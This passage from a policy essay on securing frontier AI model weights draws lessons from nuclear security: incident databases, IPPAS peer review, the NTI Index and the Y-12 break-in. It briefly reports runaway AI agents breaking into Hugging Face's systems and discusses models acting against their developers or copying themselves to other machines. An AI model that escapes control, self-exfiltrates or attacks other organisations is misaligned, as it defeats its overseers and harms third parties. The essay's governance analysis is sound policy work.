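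Liability is another reason for a developer to hesitate before reporting an incident. Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* left unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. If courts could use a confidential report against the company that sent it, lawyers would delay reports. A reasonable compromise would protect the report but not the underlying facts, which a prosecutor could still obtain from the company's records.

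### Channels that already exist for AI

California's SB 53 makes some reports compulsory. Large developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, much as the IAEA does. But under this provision, developers have to report a theft of weights only if it results in death or injury.

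The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Its code of practice gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the copying of weights. This definition is better suited to security, but five days is still slow when a thief can copy the weights in hours. Neither law requires the regulator to pass the details on to other developers.

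Developers also share information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such a group can move quickly because its members' security teams understand the same systems. But Hugging Face was not a member, and most companies that a runaway agent might attack are not members either.

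Governments have also taken up incident sharing, which Brookings lists among the main AI topics at the G7 summit in 2026. In November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron, a group of governments and companies signed what the French call the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits signatories to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI, and other early signs of serious harm. Governments also promise secure channels for whistle-blowers, who could reveal incidents that a company had decided not to report.

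The details are much weaker than that commitment. The signatories "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They name no office to receive alerts and set no deadline for sending them. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The Dutch government lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, while Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six states and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI and Hugging Face but omit the United States, China, Google and Meta.

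A common classification of incidents would be useful if the signatories agreed on one. The IAEA had been collecting reports for twenty years before participating states agreed in 2015 on a definition of "trafficking" for the Database. AI companies and governments could avoid some of that trouble by deciding early whether, for example, an agent escaping from a test belongs in the same category as a hacker breaking in.

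### When a member's government may be the thief

The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database works partly because governments usually want the same outcome. If smugglers carry stolen plutonium across a border, the countries on both sides want to find it. Governments may not share that goal when model weights are stolen, because one of them may have ordered the theft.

A detailed report would help that government. Suppose its spies used five staff accounts to reach a developer's weights, and the developer's report lists three. The spies then know that they can no longer use those three accounts, but that the other two are probably still safe. They also learn which alarm detected them. The IAEA's all-or-nothing restriction on Part 2 would keep these details from the spies, but also from every potential victim.

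One remedy is to let the reporting country choose who receives its reports. Within hours, the developer would send the technical traces to its own government and to other developers it trusts, and the government would pass them to allies. A wider body that includes rival states would get only a short report, after the developer had fixed the vulnerability. This report could follow Part 1 of the nuclear form, which has no entry for a suspect, so a state could report a theft without accusing another member. Even if the report left out the developer's name, readers could often guess it because there are so few frontier developers.

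A central office that decided case by case whom to exclude would be worse. Its staff would have to name a suspect before telling anyone about an incident, and the evidence for that takes weeks to gather. The excluded government would also notice that it had been left out.

A body that includes rivals has a better chance of sharing information about attacks by runaway agents and ordinary criminals. No government gained from the July break-in, and agents that escape in one country can attack companies in any other. But victims may not know at first what kind of attacker they face. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it or which model they ran on, and it could not rule out a foreign intelligence service.

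Reports should therefore go first to the small circle, then be shared more widely once investigators have reason to think that no member government was responsible. The victim's government might prefer to keep them in the small circle, perhaps because it wants to watch the thief secretly, but other developers would remain exposed to the same attack. To limit that exposure, the short report could go to all members after 30 days unless the government recorded a reason for withholding it. An auditor with access to secrets could review those reasons every year.

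## Checking security that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can read a country's nuclear security rules, but very few people can see whether its sites follow them. Neighbours and fuel suppliers still want some assurance, and two organisations try to provide it. The IAEA sends foreign experts, who see some of a country's secrets and write a confidential report. NTI scores every country from public information and publishes the results.

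### Peer review by invitation

The IAEA set up its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) in 1995. It sends a team only when a government asks for one. Under the IAEA's *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014), the government and the agency agree on the scope, which can include national rules, a nuclear facility, transport, other radioactive material and computer security. The process usually takes nine to twelve months:

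1. Three or four months before the visit, the team leader and an IAEA officer meet the hosts to settle the schedule, the sites and the handling of notes.
2. The agency proposes experts from other member states, and the host government confirms each one. A team typically has five to eight people.
3. At least a month ahead, the hosts send their laws, regulations and a description of who does what, in English.
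4. For about ten working days, the team reads documents, interviews officials and operators, and watches how security works at the chosen sites.
5. The team leaves a draft report. The hosts have four weeks to comment before the agency completes it.

The report distinguishes between recommendations and suggestions, and the government is free to ignore both. A recommendation must be based on the Convention, the code of conduct on radioactive sources, or the top two tiers of the Nuclear Security Series. A suggestion can be based on the lower tiers or on what the experts have seen work elsewhere.

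The first missions went to Bulgaria and Slovenia in 1996. The hundredth went to Zambia in 2023, and by May 2025 more than 60 countries had hosted one, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025). The agency recommends a follow-up mission after three to five years to check what the hosts have done about its advice. Only 22 of the first 96 missions were follow-ups. Some of the other 74 were too recent to need one, but many governments seem never to have requested a follow-up after receiving advice.

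### What the experts can find out

The guidelines state that a mission is not a regulatory inspection or an audit. The team may lack the time or the secret information to judge whether a site's defences would work, but it can examine how the operator tests them. In the earlier example of a 14-minute theft, a team that could not see the response times might learn that the operator times its guards every month, but not that the guards have only four minutes to spare.

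The hosts help choose the sites, decide which secrets to share, and must agree to any photograph or diagram in the draft. A government that wanted a flattering report could steer the team towards its best plant.

However, it would gain little by doing so, because hardly anyone else will read the report. This is the best argument for confidentiality, since an official who can admit a problem privately is more likely to get useful advice. But the same secrecy makes a mission weak evidence for outsiders, because the government can announce that it hosted a team without disclosing what the team found.

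The IAEA gives one copy of the report to the hosts, keeps another, and needs the government's permission to show it to anybody else. The public usually gets only a press release, though some governments release more. Canada, for example, published an edited version of the report on its 2015 mission. The agency also runs a database of more than 500 good practices that teams have noticed, which is open only to each country's designated contacts. It has published a selection of them in *International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS)*, a brochure marking the hundredth mission. The database and the brochure are useful to a regulator looking for ideas, but they don't reveal a country's weaknesses to its neighbours.

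*Making the IAEA IPPAS General and Sustainable* (2019), by the nuclear security experts' group NSGEG, discusses making these reviews a general practice. If every state hosted one on a fixed schedule, a refusal would stand out. At present, a government that has never invited a team may be hiding something, or it may simply not have arranged a review yet.

### Scoring countries from public information

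NTI published its first Nuclear Security Index in January 2012. It produces the Index with what is now called Economist Enterprise, a research business in the Economist group, whose researchers read laws, official reports and news coverage and interview experts. The 2026 edition has three rankings. One ranks the 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable nuclear material on how well they secure it against theft. Another ranks the 154 countries and areas with less or none on their support for global efforts. The third ranks 48 countries and areas with nuclear facilities on their protection against sabotage. A country can appear in both a theft ranking and the sabotage ranking.

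NTI groups its indicators into five categories.

| Category | Examples of what it counts | Where NTI uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | Amount of material, number of sites, whether stocks are growing | The 22 countries with material; sabotage |
| Security and control measures | Rules on physical protection, accounting, insiders, armed response and computer security | The 22 countries with material; sabotage |
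| Global norms | Treaties joined, voluntary pledges, assurances to other states | All three rankings |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | Laws that carry out the treaties, an independent regulator | All three rankings |
| Risk environment | Political stability, corruption, armed conflict | All three rankings |

The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and is a weighted average, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the facts. Suppose a country scores 90 in four categories but 30 for quantities and sites, because it has a lot of material in many places. It gets 78 if quantities and sites count for 20 per cent of the total, and 84 if they count for 10 per cent. Among the 22 countries ranked in 2026, that change in weight would move it from tenth place to fourth.

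Governments can check the data before publication. For one earlier edition, NTI gave them six to eight weeks. For another, it invited 49 countries and areas to comment, and 26 appear to have done so.

### The 2026 scores

The United States lost ten points, more than any country has lost between editions, according to NTI's *Findings* (2026). Russia lost seven. NTI attributes the two declines to suspended international cooperation, growing stocks of weapons-usable material and weaker oversight. It says three American executive orders from 2025 undermined the independence of the nuclear regulator. Russia has made about 4,000 kg of new weapons-usable material since the 2023 edition.

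| Country | Score in 2026 | Change from 2023 | Rank out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 92 | None | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 82 | +5 | 6 |
| Germany | 81 | −5 | 7 |
| Belarus | 70 | +7 | 12 |
| United States | 66 | −10 | 14 |
| Russia | 47 | −7 | 18, tied with Pakistan |
| North Korea | 25 | +5 | 22 |

NTI changes its method with each edition and rescores the earlier ones to match, so these changes should not come from the new questions.

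The full list is less gloomy than the headline, with ten of the 22 countries gaining points, eight losing some and four staying the same. The decline was broader in the previous edition, when NTI reported that the median score had fallen by 2.5 points, the first such fall in the Index's history. The 2026 figures look more like a steep drop in two countries that hold most of the world's material, which may well be worse than a broad decline.

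Many of the other findings concern missing rules. Of the 50 countries and areas with weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities, only 12 require both realistic, threat-based evaluations and regular mock attacks. Only 14 require operators to assess their security culture. Nine countries with nuclear facilities have no basic requirement to protect them from cyber attack.

All of these are facts about what the law requires. Belarus has ratified the amended Convention on physical protection since attending its 2022 review conference as an observer, which probably explains part of its seven-point gain. Ratifying a treaty is worth doing, but it does not itself improve the physical protection of a site. North Korea gained five points even though almost no outsider has seen how it guards its nuclear sites.

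The number of countries in the ranking is better evidence about security than most of the scores. According to NTI (2012), 32 countries had at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in 2012. There are now 22. A country that has shipped its last highly enriched uranium abroad has none left to steal, and the country that received the shipment can confirm the transfer.

### The break-in at Y-12

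The first Index ranked the United States 13th of those 32 countries, tied with Belgium. Security Magazine's *Report Ranks Countries on Nuclear Security* (2012) noted that the United States would have ranked second with fewer nuclear sites. So the country looked close to the best in the world on rules and commitments.

Six months later, on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun named Megan Rice, cut through the fences of the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the United States stores highly enriched uranium for weapons. They reached the outer wall of the storage building but did not get inside. They painted slogans on the wall, splashed it with blood and hit it with a hammer.

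The Energy Department's inspector general found that the site had the alarms, cameras and armed guards that the rules required. The alarms went off, but guards were used to false alarms, and a camera that could have shown them the intruders had been out of order for months. One guard heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work. Government officials at the site had known of some of the problems but took a hands-off approach to the contractor that ran it.

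The Index could not have detected any of this, because no law was missing and nobody publishes lists of broken cameras. NTI had said in the first edition that the Index was not a site-by-site review of "guns, guards, and gates". But one break-in does not prove the ranking wrong, because a country can be well protected on average and still have one badly run site. Testing the ranking properly would require comparing scores with failures in many countries, and most governments do not publish their failures.

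A visiting team might have done better, because experts who watched the control room for a day could have noticed the dead camera or asked why nobody reacted to alarms. The United States has shown an IPPAS team round a reactor facility at Sandia, one of its weapons laboratories, so a visit to a military site is possible. But the US government would have had to invite the team to Y-12.

Even official inspectors can be misled. After the break-in at Y-12, the Energy Department sent inspectors to test how much the guards knew about security, and the inspectors found a copy of the test in a guard's vehicle. Someone had circulated it in advance. An unannounced test of whether guards respond to an alarm is harder to prepare for than a questionnaire.

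### Objections to the Index

A government with a low score can say that it protects its material well but keeps the rules secret. The Index cannot distinguish such a government from one with no rules. To address this, NTI lets governments correct the data, but they have to disclose information to do so. A government could gain points by publishing an existing regulation without hiring any more guards. Publication still has some value, because a regulator or journalist can then ask whether sites comply.

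Governments can also complain that they lose points for things their nuclear regulators don't control, such as corruption or a war nearby. NTI reasonably includes these because they affect a country's ability to carry out its rules. A bribed guard, for example, can defeat a good regulation. But a score can then fall when nobody at a nuclear site has done anything differently, so the category scores are a better guide to the regulator's work than the total.

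The weights are harder to defend. When NTI launched the Index, it said there was no global consensus about which steps matter most. According to NTI, visitors to the first edition's website could change the weights and download a full spreadsheet. Anyone who thought the number of sites counted for too much could check the American rank without it.

Governments cite the Index when it favours them, as Finland did when it mentioned its scores in its progress report to the 2016 nuclear security summit. The Index also gives governments a reason to accept peer review. In the 2023 edition, Belarus and the United Kingdom raised their scores on one indicator by hosting peer review missions. NTI could see that the missions had taken place, but not what they had found.

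### Evaluators inside AI companies

Developers of frontier models have used outside testers for several years, mostly to find out what the models can do. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, that it had given testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of capabilities and behaviour including deception, hacking and help with laboratory work. Such tests help show how dangerous a model is, but they do not show how well it is protected, just as measuring the hazard from plutonium does not show whether its vault is locked.

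Access has since become deeper. In February and March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies had to approve any non-public facts that METR published, so METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

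METR worked in a similar way when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that models might automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) lists what the reviewers saw that the public did not: five passages missing from the published report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers also try to mark each conclusion that depends on private evidence. A government that published an edited IPPAS mission report could similarly let the team leader add a sentence on whether the missing parts would change a reader's view.

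In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The comparison with banks is only partly right. Bank examiners work for the government and have legal powers, so a bank cannot refuse them access. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to give it, and Anthropic could presumably end the arrangement. But METR can tell the public more than an examiner can, because American law keeps examiners' ratings of individual banks confidential.

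OpenAI announced four embedded assessors of its own in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the assessors to delay publication, which gives it somewhat more control than Anthropic has over METR. Having four assessors helps because OpenAI would find it harder to win over four organisations than one, but each might see only the part of the company it assesses.

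Neither announcement appears to include the theft of model weights in what will be reviewed. The assessors' earlier work was mostly about what a model might do. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page says its July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. An evaluator with a staff account might well happen to notice that too many people can open the weights, but that is different from spending two weeks trying to steal them.

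### Public ratings of AI developers

The Future of Life Institute also publishes an AI Safety Index, the closest AI equivalent to NTI's index. The July 2025 edition assessed seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas. A panel of experts graded each company from A to F, based on public documents and the companies' answers to the institute's survey. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+.

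Protecting model weights is not one of the six areas, though a company may get some indirect credit if its written safety policy covers it. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman launched in 2024, did rate companies on security. It had the same limitation as NTI's Index, because Stein-Perlman could credit a company for a published commitment but could not check whether the company had kept it.

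| Arrangement | Is weight security examined? | Who can redact or delay | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Apparently not as a set task | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | METR's conclusions, which Anthropic cannot veto |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Apparently not as a set task | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Each assessor's findings within its agreed scope |
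| Future of Life Institute grades | Only through what companies write or answer | Nobody, but companies choose what to disclose | Grades and the reasons for them |

Public ratings of frontier developers have one advantage over ratings of countries, because there are so few developers that a panel can read nearly everything each one publishes. But a developer can improve its grade by writing a better policy, much as a state can by ratifying a treaty.

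### A check on the weights themselves

The security reviews that reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 covered protection against theft, but RAND apparently assessed Anthropic from outside the company. METR has had access inside Anthropic but has published mainly on how models behave. A single team needs both that access and the job of testing security.

That team would need people with different skills. Someone good at detecting deception in a model may know little about hardware encryption or how to get past a data centre's guards. The IAEA chooses experts with complementary skills for each mission, and an AI review could do the same. A regulator should choose the team, or at least keep the list that a developer picks from, because reviewers who depend on a company for their next invitation have a reason to be lenient.

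The reviewers would also be a risk. If a developer had limited access to its weights to 20 people, giving six reviewers the same access would raise the number by 30 per cent. Reviewers rarely need that access, because they can test the defences by trying to get a dummy file out without anyone noticing. The file would be the same size as the weights and sit on the same servers under the same controls.

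Such a test would also produce results that a developer could safely publish. For example, the developer could report that testers tried 40 ways to copy the dummy file, that three worked, and that all three had been fixed by June. Customers would learn how well the security performed, and the report would help a thief very little once the repairs were done. Readers learn much less from a statement that the company has an insider threat programme, which only describes a rule. If one of the three methods still worked in June, the reviewers could report that a serious weakness remained open, without describing it. The developer should be able to remove technical details from the report, but not the statement that a serious weakness remains.

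## Would states agree to a common security baseline for AI?

Governments that distrusted one another agreed on the IAEA's guidance because each wanted the others to lock up their plutonium. A similar baseline for frontier AI depends on five claims:

1. A theft of model weights in one country endangers people in others.
2. Governments share an interest in preventing such thefts.
3. They can describe good protection without revealing their own.
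4. Companies will comply.
5. A text that binds nobody will still change what companies and governments do.

The claim about shared interests is the most doubtful, because a rival government may be the likeliest thief.

### Harm that crosses borders

Someone who steals a model's weights in California can run them on chips anywhere. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published just before the two presidents met in Beijing in May, argues that people could misuse a model to cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whether its developer is in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

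Nuclear sites are one possible target for an attacker using AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarises meetings between nuclear security experts and AI developers, two groups that had had little contact. The experts worried most that someone could use a model to combine planning documents, licence applications and satellite pictures to find a weakly defended plant. They expected models to help less with the attack itself, and some doubted that the newest models added much to older tools. An attacker could also use an ordinary paid service, so the theft of a model matters most when the developer's safeguards would have blocked the request.

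A government may also have too little reason to require good protection when much of the harm it would prevent falls abroad. Suppose a more secure data centre costs a developer $1 billion and spares it an expected loss of $600 million. It also spares other people $2 billion in expected losses, but only $300 million of that in the developer's own country. The developer would not build it voluntarily, and its government might not require it either, because the country would spend $1 billion to save $900 million. Other countries would save the remaining $1.7 billion, so their governments have a reason to press for a common rule.

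### Why nuclear rivals could agree

The United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, so neither had much use for a few kilograms of the other's plutonium, but both had reason to fear a terrorist who got hold of it. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States helped pay for fences, sensors and accounting equipment at Russian nuclear sites, which it would probably not have done if it had planned to steal from them. Russia ended most of that work at the end of 2014.

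States have stolen nuclear knowledge from one another. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan in 1975. INFCIRC/225 offers little protection against this kind of spying, and rivals never agreed on guidance for keeping weapon designs from one another. Frontier model weights and research secrets are more like those designs than like plutonium, because a state that is behind can use them to catch up.

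### What a rival government wants

Malay Mail (2026) reported in May that the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. It also reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was planning a "protocol" with China to keep AI models away from non-state actors. The accusation and the plan can both be sincere, because governments' interests depend on who is stealing the technology.

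| Possible thief | What the developer's government wants | What a rival government probably wants |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists | To stop them | To stop them |
| Criminals | To stop them | To stop them, unless they attack only foreigners |
| The rival's spies | To stop them | To help them |
| The model itself, acting against its developer | To stop it | To stop it, if the harm could spread |

Good protection stops spies as well as terrorists, so a rival government that wants its own spies to succeed has a reason to oppose it. Suppose a government thinks terrorists have a 2 per cent chance each year of stealing a foreign model and using it to do the country $50 billion of damage. It also thinks its own spies have a 30 per cent chance of stealing the model, which would be worth $10 billion to it. Protection that stopped both would save the government $1 billion a year on average but cost it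 $3 billion in lost spying, so it would prefer the foreign developer's security to stay weak.

If terrorists could instead do $500 billion of damage, perhaps by starting a pandemic, the expected saving would be $10 billion a year and the government should support better protection. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that governments would have to believe very large damage is possible before they had reason to support better protection. A government that is behind in AI and doubts the worst predictions has little reason to help protect the leading country's models.

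RAND's security level SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the strongest intelligence agencies. A government could therefore compromise by supporting SL3 for everyone and objecting to SL4 on technical grounds, which would let it keep spying. In the first example, it would save the $1 billion without losing the $3 billion. But the compromise may not last, because AI is making criminals more capable, and the measures that keep them out will increasingly hinder spies too.

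The United States can protect American data centres without China's permission. Opposed interests do the most damage in a committee that works by consensus, where a rival can weaken the text for everyone. The roles could also change if a Chinese developer took the lead, since American intelligence agencies would then have more to gain from weak protection in China.

### Fears that rivals share

Fear of terrorists and criminals is the most promising basis for an agreement. Bessent said the United States and China would discuss "best practices" for keeping models from non-state actors, in an interview quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Unofficial talks have helped prepare for this. Tech Policy Press describes meetings that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held since 2019, as well as a Brookings report this year on how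 both sides understand the risks from non-state actors.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the official talks to stay modest, with technical experts exchanging good practice on cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but not negotiating a treaty. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models. A former Biden official, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, also supports narrow talks, but combined with maximum pressure on China. Either approach could produce advice on keeping criminals out, but neither would produce a promise to stop spying.

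Governments may also fear that a model will act against its developer, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Limits on outgoing data and on the code that can run near the weights would make it harder for a model to copy itself to another machine. The same limits would hinder spies, but a government that feared losing control of AI enough might accept that.

The United States and China have taken small steps in this direction. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in November the presidents agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither agreement commits developers to protecting their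 model weights, but both suggest that the rivals can agree on dangers that don't depend on who is ahead.

### Agreeing without the rival

A security baseline can protect the states that adopt it even if their main adversary doesn't, unlike an arms control treaty, which is of little use if that adversary refuses to sign. If the United States and its allies all protected frontier weights to SL4, Chinese spies would find them harder to steal whether or not China joined.

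Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects an international AI agency to start this way. Including China would make countries less likely to undercut one another on security. But he thinks general antagonism, Chinese objections to American chip controls, and Western fears of espionage could each keep China out.

Allies also compete for AI business and sometimes spy on one another. In 2013, the press reported that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Allies would probably accept a common security baseline more readily than inspections by one another's intelligence agencies.

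Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" to bring in other countries. Countries that make the best AI chips and the machines for producing them would refuse large exports to any state without a certified system for overseeing frontier AI. He argues that chip supply is easier to control than nuclear supply because many steps in making the chips have only one to three suppliers, while nuclear goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list have between 6 and 59. Buyers also can't stockpile the chips for long, because new ones soon replace them.

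Such a condition would work best on buyers with no other source. Belfield names Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large importers that might resent it. It would work less well on China, where Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus that tighter controls will only push the country's firms towards self-sufficiency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, has suggested using market access instead. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he wants companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call before they can sell in a market. That requirement could reach a developer that makes its own chips but still needs foreign customers.

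### When developers give the weights away

From the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied highly enriched uranium to research reactors abroad, and they later spent decades recovering much of it. A developer that publishes model weights cannot recover them.

DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Meta and OpenAI in the United States, and Mistral in France have all published the weights of capable models, and their governments have generally allowed it. A government that lets companies publish a model with some dangerous ability can't consistently say it wants to keep that ability from terrorists.

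Many countries want access to AI more than they want to deny it to others. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at a summit there in November that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). An open model lets a country do much of this without asking a foreign company. China has also been building ties through AI. Asia Times counts 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, that formed partnerships with China in July.

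Open release also limits how long a security baseline can keep an ability from criminals. If open models stay as close behind in hacking as AISI found, a gang that fails to steal a closed model may only have to wait half a year for a comparable open one. That delay is useful if software companies use it to fix flaws, but it is much less useful against biological weapons, because a population can't protect itself that quickly.

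Countries whose companies release models openly still have an interest in security. A company that plans to publish a model in June doesn't want a competitor to steal it in March, and it may never publish its training methods. Governments could therefore agree that the developer should decide when weights leave its premises, even if they disagree about whether it should publish them. This is a narrower aim than keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands, but it gives Chinese, American and European companies a reason to support the same text.

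To go further, governments would have to set a level of dangerous capability above which developers may not publish weights. That might be possible for biological weapons. According to The Wire China, American media reported that misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was on the agenda for the May summit. MacCarthy and Schonander advise leaving open-source policy out of the talks, which suggests that an agreement would be hard to reach.

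### Describing protection without revealing it

States can probably publish common requirements while keeping their own defences secret, since the nuclear guidance has worked this way for decades.

Drafting a common baseline could reveal what states know about attacks. If American officials insisted on a clause about signals leaking through power cables, Chinese officials might guess that American agencies had used that method or been attacked with it. Officials worried about this might stay silent and leave the text weaker. They could avoid part of the problem by starting from RAND's published list of 38 ways to steal model weights, which shows only what a research organisation knew in 2024. Allies could add a restricted annex, although a leak would then affect all of them.

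### Whether companies would comply

Belfield thinks regulators could focus on five to ten companies, because few others can afford frontier training. These companies already have commercial reasons to protect their weights from criminals, so most would probably accept SL3. It is less clear that they would accept stronger protection. If SL4 slowed research by 10 per cent, a developer would lose about five weeks' work in a year. It might tolerate that if its competitors lost as much, but not if one of them were in a country without the rule.

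Companies may also resist inspection. Belfield notes that in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much to protect. Companies that accepted self-regulation in September's White House accord might also accept a written baseline but refuse to let a foreign official check whether they follow it.

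### Whether a non-binding text would matter

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in September that voluntary pauses in AI development would fail if they were isolated, unverifiable and uneven, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A developer that pauses alone falls behind its competitors, but one that protects its weights still gets much of the benefit even if others don't protect theirs, because its weights are harder to steal. Voluntary guidance is therefore more likely to work for security than for a pause, at least until the measures become expensive.

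The nuclear record gives this claim moderate support, since regulators and suppliers have given INFCIRC/225 legal force. It is much harder to show how many sites became safer as a result, because governments might have improved some of them anyway. AI guidance would probably follow a similar pattern, with the largest effects in countries that had no rules of their own.

### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

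In 2023, companies, academics, the Pope and Guterres were among those who proposed an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield's version would set standards, monitor compliance, and help more countries benefit from AI. It would start with shared tests and remote monitoring. Inspections of data centres might come much later, since the IAEA did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

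Belfield answers three common criticisms. The first is that governments don't agree on how dangerous AI is. He replies that tests of new models will supply evidence. The tests have since supplied a good deal, but governments still disagree about what to do. The second is that AI is intangible software. He replies that training takes huge data centres, which inspectors can find and monitor. This reply works for a rule about who may train a model, but it is weaker for theft, because the thing to protect is the software itself. The third is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield cites assessments that credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting breaches. These assessments mostly concern its checks on states, and would be little help in judging whether its security advice stops thieves.

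Belfield also assumes that AI progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power. He accepts that his proposals would be less compelling if better algorithms, or training distributed across many sites, changed this.

Other critics reject the comparison itself. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has long argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) cites his 2024 work as an example of the view that an IAEA for AI is unworkable. His argument is persuasive against an agency for all of AI, since no inspector could follow every use of it. It is weaker against a baseline that covers only the stored weights of a few models, much as governments regulate the storage of explosives without regulating all of chemistry.

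Krawec takes no side on whether to create the agency. She assesses whether each of 24 IAEA verification tools could work for AI. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports by developers come next. She rates a compulsory list of all the hardware in a data centre lowest, because it needs an authority that can demand it. The database could record known breaches and each company's security promises. None of these tools would reveal a stolen copy of the weights, since a data centre has the same number of chips after a theft as before.

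All of these proposals borrow mainly from IAEA safeguards. The IAEA reviews the security of nuclear plants only when a government invites it, although Belfield writes as if it monitored their security. A body that only wrote guidance and sent experts on request would do far less than the agency Belfield proposes, but governments would find it much easier to accept.

### Positions in late 2026

On 23 November, at the summit in Barbados, Guterres called on countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, and independent oversight of advanced models, allAfrica reports. The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).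 He cited nuclear energy as a technology that people trust because its makers had to answer for it. He did not list protection against theft separately, though it would fit under "safeguards and standards". He leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to pursue the idea.

In the same debate, China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and warned against stretching the idea of national security, building technological barriers and forming rival blocs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Xinhua's fuller report in Chinese, *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), adds that he wanted widely agreed standards, AI that stays under human control, and action to keep terrorists from using new technology. China could support global guidance on these terms, but it would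 probably see an allied baseline enforced through chip exports as the kind of bloc Fu opposed. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China preferred technical talks with the United States to political ones, which would suit the drafting of security guidance.

The American position is less favourable to a global text. At a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) reports the word as "globalist" rather than "robust". If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules in particular.

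The Trump administration may still accept voluntary security advice, since Bessent has proposed sharing best practices. The America First Policy Institute's *President Trump’s AI Leadership is winning support* goes further and argues that the United States could use technical means to verify agreements with China. The institute is a think tank sympathetic to Trump, not part of the government, but its paper suggests that not all of his supporters oppose such agreements.

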